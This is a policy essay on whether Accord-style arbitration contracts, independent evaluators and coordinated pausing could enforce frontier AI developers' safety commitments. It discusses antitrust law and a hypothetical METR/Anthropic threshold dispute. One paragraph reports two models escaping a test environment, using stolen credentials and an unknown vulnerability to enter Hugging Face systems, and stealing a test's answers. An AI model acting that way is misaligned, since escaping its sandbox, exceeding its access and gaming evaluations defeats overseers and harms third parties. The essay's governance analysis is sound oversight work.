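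### The evaluators and the Safety Inspector

The main difference between the Accord's inspector and these evaluators is that the inspector's position was more secure. No single clothing brand controlled the budget or could end the appointment, whereas Transluce's access ends after six weeks and Apollo Research's after four months, and both will need OpenAI's agreement to continue. Funding is a lesser difference. The brands paid for the inspections through their contributions to the programme, while Transluce works for OpenAI without a fee.

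The Accord's inspector also had more control than Transluce over what the public learned. Article 8 ordinarily kept even the Steering Committee from interfering with the inspector's reports, and Article 19 kept only the links between brands and particular factories confidential. OpenAI has the right to ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see.

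AI developers have good reason to keep more information secret than clothing brands do. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could itself be dangerous, unlike a report that a factory's fire exit is locked. The weakness is that the company under examination decides first what is too sensitive to disclose, and OpenAI's assessors can appeal only within OpenAI's own structure. The tribunal in the 2016 cases also allowed redactions, but it ruled on any that the parties disputed.

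The largest difference from the Accord is what happens after a finding. Under it, a union could bring a claim against a brand that did not act on the inspector's findings. If METR finds that a safeguard at Anthropic is too weak, it can publish that conclusion, and Anthropic can then decide what to do about it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability with three requirements: outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost finds all three in American regulation of medical devices, where the Food and Drug Administration can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. The embedded evaluators meet much of the first requirement and perhaps some of the second, but they have no power to impose consequences.

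### Agreements that come closest

No public agreement seems to let a neutral third party rule on whether a frontier developer has kept a safety commitment. A few have some of the necessary parts.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats to them and worrying new capabilities, and it shows that the developers can sign a common safety document. Its full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a way to settle disputes. Even if it does, an arbitrator could decide only whether a company had told the others about a flaw, not whether it should have released the flawed model. The likely claimants would also be competitors, and competing companies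 seldom accused one another under the Bangladesh Accord.

OpenAI has a more substantial agreement with a public official. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, as part of the deal that let it restructure as a for-profit company under the Foundation's control. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to add a director who did not sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI thus kept a precise promise to a named party that could enforce it. The *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the Foundation for doing the bare minimum, which is a common result of precise promises. However, the attorney general is not a neutral judge, and a dispute over the memorandum would presumably go to court.

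The newest joint promise is weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board might put pressure on a company that ignored the pledge, but it could not order the company to do anything without a law or a contract.

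That leaves the agreements with the evaluators, which are at least made with independent organisations. If OpenAI withheld transcripts it had agreed to show Transluce, Transluce might have a claim for breach of contract. But if the transcripts showed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, Transluce could write a report and send it to OpenAI for redaction.

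## Who would sign a binding AI safety agreement and who could enforce it

The clothing brands that signed the Accord promised to police other companies, which they could do because they were those companies' customers. A frontier AI developer that signed a similar contract would be promising to restrain itself.

That would make some disputes simpler. A developer that promised not to release a model before an outside test could not blame a supplier for a breach, because it controls its own releases. But keeping the promise could cost a developer much more than it cost a brand, which could drop a factory and buy the same shirts elsewhere. A developer that holds back its best model has only older ones to sell. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence, whereas the Accord's engineers inspected factories that the brands did not own.

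The oil schemes are a closer precedent, but the tanker owners promised only to pay for spills, not to keep risky ships in port.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply the Accord to AI developers, so specialists have not yet had a chance to criticize the comparison.

### Dunning's conditions applied to AI

AI has had a serious scare but no disaster comparable to Rana Plaza. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier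 development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The breach alarmed the industry but did not lead to a binding contract. The brands could sign the Accord so soon after Rana Plaza partly because a draft already existed. No comparable text seems to have been ready in July 2026.

Public pressure on AI developers has a mixed record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking every laboratory to pause some training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Newer pressure came from inside the companies in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to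 build the tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and that both companies endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI also helped shape the wording. Gap and H&M faced less friendly pressure. The AI companies' support for the statement shows that they want a way to slow down together, but not that they would let an outsider enforce a slowdown.

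Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California came closer to asking for an Accord in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. They did not say who would act if verification found a breach.

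Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the garment trade that Dunning described, so their leaders could all negotiate together. But each company that stays out matters more. The Accord worked without Gap and Wal-Mart, whereas an AI developer might refuse to hold back a model if even one close rival didn't sign. The problem is also less geographically concentrated than the Accord's, because the leading developers are in rival countries.

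Precise duties are harder to write for AI than for buildings. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in regulation that also applies to contracts. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that regulators of frontier AI begin mostly with broad principles under close supervision and add rules as knowledge improves. An arbitrator who sees the parties only after a dispute has begun cannot supervise this way, so the contract would need more rules from the start and a procedure for updating them.

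Tests for dangerous capabilities would not yet supply a precise rule. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, testers do not yet know how to make such tests reliable or complete, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can alter the result. They also cite an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but that being able to answer them doesn't show that a model can help.

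The Accord suggests a partial solution. An AI contract could make a named evaluator's result trigger the duty, as the Safety Inspector's findings did, whether or not everyone agrees that the model is dangerous. A developer that signed would have to accept that it would sometimes hold back a harmless model.

### Who could take the unions' place

IndustriALL and UNI could enforce the Accord because they had signed it, had some money, saw the committee's papers and did not depend on the brands. They also spoke for the workers in the factories, whereas nobody has a comparable claim to speak for everyone an AI system might harm.

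Standing, the right to bring a claim, is the easiest of these to arrange because a contract can give it to any signatory. Several candidates already have agreements with a developer, but no public agreement lets them enforce the developer's safety framework.

| Candidate | Existing legal link to a developer | Money for a case | Access to evidence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Access agreements | Some, mostly from donors | Very good while access lasts | Need the developer's consent to continue |
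| Employees | Employment contracts | Little individually | Very good, but confidential | Weak |
| Nonprofits | Usually none | Depends on donors | Poor | Strong |
| Insurers | Insurance policies | Ample | Good if the policy requires it | Fair, though the developer is a customer |
| Large customers | Purchase contracts | Ample | Mostly the product they use | Weak if they rely on it |
| Cloud providers | Computing contracts | Ample | Computing use, not safety tests | Weak if they are also investors |
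| Rival developers | Industry agreements | Ample | Mostly public models | Strong, but with an obvious motive |
| Governments | Laws and a few agreements | Ample | Good where the law compels disclosure | Varies with who is in office |

Evaluators would not make good claimants, even though they know the most about whether a developer is keeping its promises. If METR could take Anthropic to arbitration, Anthropic's engineers would have a reason to tell METR less, and the company would have a reason to stop working with it. The Accord mostly avoided this problem by having the inspector handle inspections and the unions bring claims.

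Employees may know of a breach, but they would be suing the company that pays them. An association with its own legal fund could bring the case for them. The contract could also protect members who gave evidence, much as the Lesotho agreement protects workers who complain of harassment. An employee statement that the chief executive also signs does not by itself provide that funding or protection.

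Cloud providers have the nearest equivalent to a clothing brand's power over its suppliers, because a developer cannot train or run a large model without computing power. They could promise a nonprofit that they would cut off any developer an evaluator had suspended, just as Florida's supermarkets stop buying from suspended farms. But some of them would be policing companies they have invested in or compete with. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google also builds frontier models itself.

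Insurers helped make the oil schemes credible, and an AI insurer could demand inspections before selling a policy. But it would care about the losses it had agreed to cover, and a catastrophe would probably exceed any policy's limit. Large customers could write safety terms into their purchase contracts, but the users who went to court over pacing in September 2026 were trying to stop it.

Rivals have the money and expertise to bring a claim. They can also do some checking themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's public models in 2025. But a developer that accused a competitor would have to show its confidential evidence to the competitor's lawyers or ask to see the competitor's, and observers could reasonably suspect it of trying to delay the competitor's product. Governments have the most power, and they need arbitration least because they can act without it.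 Nolan reports that the Trump administration used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models for several weeks in 2026, without involving a tribunal.

A coalition of nonprofits is probably the best claimant, if evaluators supply the evidence. It would need a secure budget, since even the global union federations relied on free lawyers. All the signatories could pay into a legal fund in proportion to their size, as the brands paid for the Accord's inspections, and an independent trustee could hold the money. Developers would dislike helping to pay for claims against themselves, but no single developer could cut off the coalition's funding.

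### Coordinated Pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a detailed scheme for a joint slowdown in 2023, called Coordinated Pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

1. Evaluators test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, stops deploying them and withholds related research.
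3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose one company's new model proves able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Two competitors with similar models would have to stop as well, even if theirs had passed every test. The Accord had no such requirement. Each brand was responsible for its own suppliers and could keep selling clothes even if another brand's factory was unsafe.

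Alaga and Schuett propose four versions, and Felstead assesses how each would fare under American antitrust law, which protects competition.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because the developers have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but still real |
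| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None, because the developers are obeying the law |

The mutual auditor version most resembles the Accord, since every company makes its promise to the same outsider. But the auditor would have to inspect the developers, raise the alarm about breaches and enforce the agreement, which would be difficult for an organisation that needs their cooperation. In June 2026 Felstead quoted Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". An arbitration clause would specify who adjudicates.

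### When rivals may not agree to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually in this group. If two developers agree not to release their next models before June, a court could well regard that as limiting output.

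Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defence. American engineers once had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which they defended by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by tests, because the danger is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

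In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed in public to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the possible victims as paid subscribers. No court seems to have ruled on the claim. If public statements can attract a lawsuit, a signed contract with penalties certainly would.

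Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that the companies had an agreement. An AI developer would probably want its duties to start only once its rivals had joined, as PVH did in 2012. That condition would help a claimant show that the rivals had acted together.

An agreement built more like the Accord could avoid some of the antitrust risk. Each developer could promise a nonprofit that it would admit evaluators, test its own models and hold back any that failed, whatever its competitors did. A failed test would then stop only that developer's work. Courts might still infer an agreement among the companies from identical contracts. But most of the duties would concern inspection and testing, and Felstead thinks joint testing and incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns.

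European Union law reaches a similar result through different rules. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Developers in a pause would argue that their case is different because they were holding back a danger rather than a public benefit. Article 101 allows an exception if the companies prove that their agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

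Arbitration would not remove the competition law problem. In *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice treated the ban on anticompetitive agreements as a matter of public policy, which is a ground for refusing to enforce an award under the New York Convention. A nonprofit could therefore win its arbitration, but a European court could refuse to enforce the award.

### Attempts to obtain an exemption

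American officials have considered the issue but not settled it. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines' safe zone covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market, so it would have been of little use to the leading AI developers. In February 2026 the agencies began an inquiry into new guidance and later extended the deadline for comments to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to protect collaboration on AI safety and cybersecurity.

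The Justice Department's antitrust chief said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but still had to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. Companies can ask antitrust agencies to review a particular plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. That is too slow for an urgent threat, but less of an obstacle for a long-term contract, which would take months to negotiate anyway.

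By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. The suspicion is fair, since a pause would protect whoever is ahead when it starts. It is also a reason to have an outsider enforce the safety work the companies promise to do in the meantime.

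Narrower exemptions have better prospects. A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would exempt some cooperation on security. Its definition of unauthorised access covers stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and trying to copy its abilities by questioning it systematically, neither of which has much to do with delaying a product. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to a specific risk. The Act protects joint research from per se condemnation but excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products.

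The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Guidance would be of limited help to developers because it does not bind private claimants, such as the users who sued in September.

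### A model of commitments in an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues used game theory to ask when binding promises work better than punishing all unsafe conduct. In their model, two developers race through about 100 rounds of work towards a large prize. A safe developer gives up a small part of its payoff each round and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one gives up nothing and moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out all its gains.

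With the paper's main settings, an unsafe developer is one and a half times as fast. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, the average payoff to a developer per round works out as follows:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but both get more when both are safe (51) than when neither is (38.5).

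The dilemma exists only for some levels of risk. Let *p* be the chance of disaster and *s* the speed of an unsafe developer compared with a safe one. If the prize is so large that the other amounts hardly matter, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

A developer that does not know what its rival will do, and thinks both choices equally likely, prefers safety only when

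*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

At one and a half times the speed, these limits are about 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, unsafe work is better for the developers as a group in the model. Above 78 per cent, self-interest is enough to make them careful. Between the two limits, they need some kind of enforcement.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a binding promise to be safe, which takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but one that promises and cheats faces a sanction. Under peer punishment, the honest rival slows the cheat down but also loses some speed itself. Under institutional punishment, a third party such as the European Union slows the cheat down without slowing the rival. They simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most.

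When the risk was low, commitments did better than punishing every unsafe developer because they left developers free to refuse, whereas blanket punishment suppressed risk-taking that was beneficial in the model. In much of the middle range of risk, blanket punishment by peers failed if it hurt the punisher as much as the developer being punished, and commitments produced more safety. Commitments worked because the developers who made and enforced promises took risks themselves whenever a rival refused to promise, so a refuser could not exploit a careful competitor. When punishment was inefficient, however, some developers promised safety and cheated.

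The result supports a penalty that puts little burden on the claimant. Arbitration between rivals would resemble peer punishment, because the accuser would have to pay lawyers and expose its own files. A funded nonprofit that brought the claims would be closer to the institution in the model.

The model's assumptions limit how well it applies to catastrophic risks. In a disaster, the unsafe developer loses its winnings but nobody outside the race is harmed. This is like judging a garment factory's safety by the owner's losses and leaving out the workers. Unsafe work can therefore count as acceptable in the model even with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, which the public presumably would not accept. The model also assumes that cheating is always visible, so nobody has to spend months arguing over documents. Developers interact only in pairs, although the researchers expect similar results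 with more of them.

### Reasons to sign and reasons to refuse

The best reason to sign is that rivals would be bound too. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Dunning, the brands were willing to pay for safer factories because their rivals would also be bound.

A contract would also make a safety promise more believable, because the developer could not change it alone. This might matter to a government deciding whether to allow a release, or to a researcher choosing an employer. A company that already intends to follow its safety framework gives up relatively little by letting someone enforce it. If a company refuses to be bound by even its easiest promises, the public has some reason to doubt the others.

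Avoiding regulation is a weaker incentive for AI developers to sign than it was for the tanker owners. American officials have already suspended models and delayed a release, and a private contract would not stop them from doing so again. At most, a developer could hope that officials would rely on the contract's inspections instead of designing their own.

Liability is the obvious reason for a developer to refuse to sign. American retailers cited it as a reason for staying out of the Accord, and an AI developer could worry about far more victims. The drafters could deny rights to outsiders and limit what a claimant could recover, as the oil schemes did. But a limit low enough to reassure a developer might also let it treat a breach as a business expense, so the tribunal would also need the power to order compliance.

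The most difficult objection concerns developers that do not sign, especially those in China. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. In the Han model, a single refusal prevents the promise from taking effect, and both developers may then take risks. A real agreement among American companies could survive without Chinese members, but only if its duties were light enough to keep while others raced ahead. Inspections and documentation would probably meet that condition, but a six-month pause probably would not.

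Some of the gap may depend on the American companies themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying the abilities of American models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Competitors cannot query an unreleased model, so withholding one might also slow imitators a little, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from making its own discoveries.

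The contract could suspend a duty when a developer that hasn't signed releases a comparable model. OpenAI's framework already has an exception of this kind, but OpenAI decides when it applies. A neutral arbitrator could check whether the other developer's model was comparable. Chinese companies could also join. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and China belongs to the New York Convention, so its courts can enforce foreign arbitral awards in commercial disputes. But Beijing might not let a private tribunal rule on a leading Chinese model, and Washington might be no more willing.

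A treaty could cover developers that would never volunteer to sign a contract. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require strict audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computation and let an international network of government safety institutes order a pause. That would be better than a contract if governments agreed to it. A contract might delay such a treaty by letting politicians say that the industry had solved the problem. Bores and colleagues anticipated this concern and wrote that they did not regard a pacing framework as a replacement for government action.

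The drafters could reduce this danger by making each duty end when an equally strict law takes effect, as treaties eventually replaced the oil schemes. The duty to pause may need a law first. A statute requiring developers to stop at a stated threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, and a contract could then give a nonprofit the right to enforce that requirement.

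## An AI safety dispute taken through arbitration step by step

METR and Anthropic disagreed in 2026 about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Their disagreement is a realistic basis for working out how a nonprofit might enforce a developer's promise, although they did not need a tribunal because METR could only publish its view.

### METR, Anthropic and a factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, not faster growth in computing power or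 other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

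METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that the company had written the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

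None of this shows that Anthropic broke its policy. Two organisations interpreted the same uncertain evidence slightly differently. The policy was also a promise that no outsider could enforce.

### A hypothetical contract

Everything from here on about a contract, a charge and a tribunal is hypothetical. Suppose an invented developer had the same evidence on the same dates, but had put the threshold into a contract with a coalition of nonprofits and several rival developers. The main terms might read:

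> 1. A developer meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is plausibly the cause.
> 2. The developer shall notify the Committee within 14 days of meeting the threshold, and within 60 days shall carry out the safeguards that the Technical Assessor requires.
> 3. Any signatory may charge another with breaking this agreement. The Committee shall decide the charge by majority vote within 21 days.
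> 4. If a party disputes the decision, or the Committee does not decide within that time, either party may refer the charge to final and binding arbitration.

The deadlines and the duty to add safeguards are invented. The last line deals with the tied votes that delayed the Accord cases. A usable contract would also name a seat, a governing law and someone to appoint arbitrators. In this example, they are The Hague, Dutch law and the PCA.

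The developer finishes its risk report on 14 August. On 6 November, the day after the assessor publishes a critical review, the coalition files a charge alleging that in August the developer already expected a doubling and should have given notice by 28 August. On 10 November the developer gives notice that it has now met the threshold.

Since that notice, the parties agree that the threshold applies and dispute only when it began to apply. If the coalition is right, the notice came 74 days late and the safeguards were due on 13 October. If the developer is right, it has done nothing wrong and has until 9 January to put them in place.

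### The technical finding

Under the Accord, a union needed to show only that the Safety Inspector had called for a repair by a certain date. The AI contract copies this by making the assessor's list of safeguards binding, which should work. Establishing whether the developer had reached the threshold is harder.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of what an assessor might produce. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

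| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Growth in the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall rates that would not have surprised METR | As low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the team was not unanimous. The assessment is careful and informative, but an arbitrator could not use it to determine whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1, and under this contract that difference decides whether the developer owes anything.

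METR also used a slightly different baseline from the threshold's. It compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI mattered much. Suppose a developer's index rose by an average of 10 points a year during METR's comparison period, by 12 a year in its best sustained stretch, and by 20 a year now. The current pace is twice the average but only 1.67 times the pace of the best stretch. Brinsa mentions that a slow patch before late 2025 may have exaggerated Anthropic's later increase. A tribunal would also have to decide whether well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, are a fair guide to "overall" progress.

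The cause is disputed too. METR's tentative estimate was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles the computing power for experiments, progress also doubles, but the computing power accounts for 45 per cent of the gain (measured in logarithms). METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but that does not answer Tadepalli, whose point is about the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. A company whose researchers have ten times as many ideas will buy more of it, and a lawyer could argue at length about whether the purchase is a separate cause or an effect of AI.

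The coalition would probably win this point because of the word "plausibly", since a cause can be plausible even when experts disagree about its size. But if the contract applied only when "AI has doubled" the pace, and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase in an exact doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level and the developer would owe nothing.

A tribunal of lawyers should not choose among these estimates. The contract could instead have the assessor, a three-person panel, decide each quarter by majority vote whether it is more likely than not that progress has at least doubled. The decision would bind both sides unless the panel had ignored its instructions or acted in bad faith. Some decisions would be wrong, but the parties would have a definite answer to act on.

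The quarterly timetable matters because nobody could start an eleven-week study after a charge and finish it within the committee's 21 days. The Accord's engineers also inspected the factories before anyone complained. The assessor would also need to change its methods as models improved. A 2026 study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues states in its title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

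A developer might object that an assessor who has criticised it before is biased. METR had criticised Anthropic in May, when its review of the company's February risk report (METR 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions. Finding fault is an assessor's job, so the contract should state that earlier criticism is not grounds for removing an assessor.

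### The committee vote

The charge next goes to a committee with equal numbers of developers and nonprofits. Under the Accord, this stage gave both sides a chance to settle without the expense of arbitration. It could do the same here, particularly since the developer already accepts that the threshold now applies.

But the developer's rivals hold the company seats. A clothing brand could read another brand's repair records and learn little of commercial use, but a rival AI company that read why this developer's research had sped up might learn how to speed up its own. Anthropic gave this concern as its reason for redacting METR's report.

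If the committee voted without seeing the evidence, its vote would be worthless. Independent people could fill the company seats, but they might not have much influence with the companies. A better solution is to limit the committee to mediation and send any dispute it can't settle to someone with the power to decide it quickly.

### Faster procedures

The first Accord case took about 17 months to settle, and AI developers replace their models much sooner than that. Anthropic's August report assessed its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5. By 9 November, less than four months after that date, Anthropic had published safety documentation for the newer Mythos 5.2.

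Release dates may understate the problem. METR's index estimate implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. At that pace, a 17-month case would span nearly three years of progress at the old rate.

UNCITRAL (2024) has published four model clauses, with explanatory notes, for disputes that need speed and technical knowledge. Two of them provide faster procedures. The time limits are in brackets, so parties can change them.

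| Procedure | Time to agree on who decides | Decision due | Latest date if extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly expedited arbitration | 7 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| Adjudication | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Arbitration on compliance with an adjudicator's decision | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |

If the parties cannot agree on an arbitrator within a week, an appointing authority chooses one. The deadline for a decision runs from the appointment, not from the complaint.

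Highly expedited arbitration is ordinary arbitration with a single arbitrator and little time, and the award is final. The 45-day period is much shorter than the six months that UNCITRAL's ordinary expedited rules allow for an award, and the notes warn against using the clause for complex disputes that require a lot of evidence. Parties can choose whether the 90-day limit is absolute. If it is and the arbitrator misses it, the loser may be able to resist the late award in court on the ground that the procedure departed from the agreement.

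Adjudication comes from the construction industry, where a builder and a client may disagree over a design while the concrete is being poured. An adjudicator, often an engineer, quickly makes a decision that both sides must obey at once. Either side can then take the dispute to full arbitration, where the tribunal starts afresh and can reach the opposite result, but the adjudicator's decision stands until the tribunal overturns it. According to UNCITRAL's notes, most parties accept the adjudicator's decision and don't go to arbitration.

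In the hypothetical dispute, suppose the committee ties on 27 November and the coalition requests adjudication on 30 November. The parties can't agree on an adjudicator, so the appointing authority finds one, who accepts on 10 December. The adjudicator must consult both sides by 13 December, the developer must respond by 24 December, and the decision is due on 9 January.

On the developer's account of the facts, 9 January is also the deadline for the safeguards, so even a very fast procedure would settle the question of lateness only when it no longer mattered in practice. The parties could save those weeks by appointing an adjudicator when they sign the contract and keeping that person on call. UNCITRAL suggests this for long projects, though it costs more and the adjudicator may turn out to be busy or to have a conflict of interest.

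If the developer ignored the decision, the coalition could not enforce it directly in a foreign court under the New York Convention, because an adjudicator's decision is not an arbitration award. It would therefore need the third procedure in the table, in which a new arbitrator decides whether the developer has obeyed the adjudicator, without reopening the dispute, and issues an award that courts can enforce. The arbitrator may also check that the adjudicator treated the parties fairly. With reasonable luck, the coalition would have this award by late February, less than four months after it filed the charge.

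The adjudication clause can fail in two ways. UNCITRAL's text provides no default appointing authority for adjudicators, so if the drafters forget to name one, a developer can block the procedure by not agreeing to any adjudicator. Alford found a similar omission in the Accord. An adjudicator may also decline a dispute that is mostly legal or too complicated to decide in the time allowed. Whether a company "expected" something in August is partly a legal question, so an engineer serving as adjudicator might well decline it.

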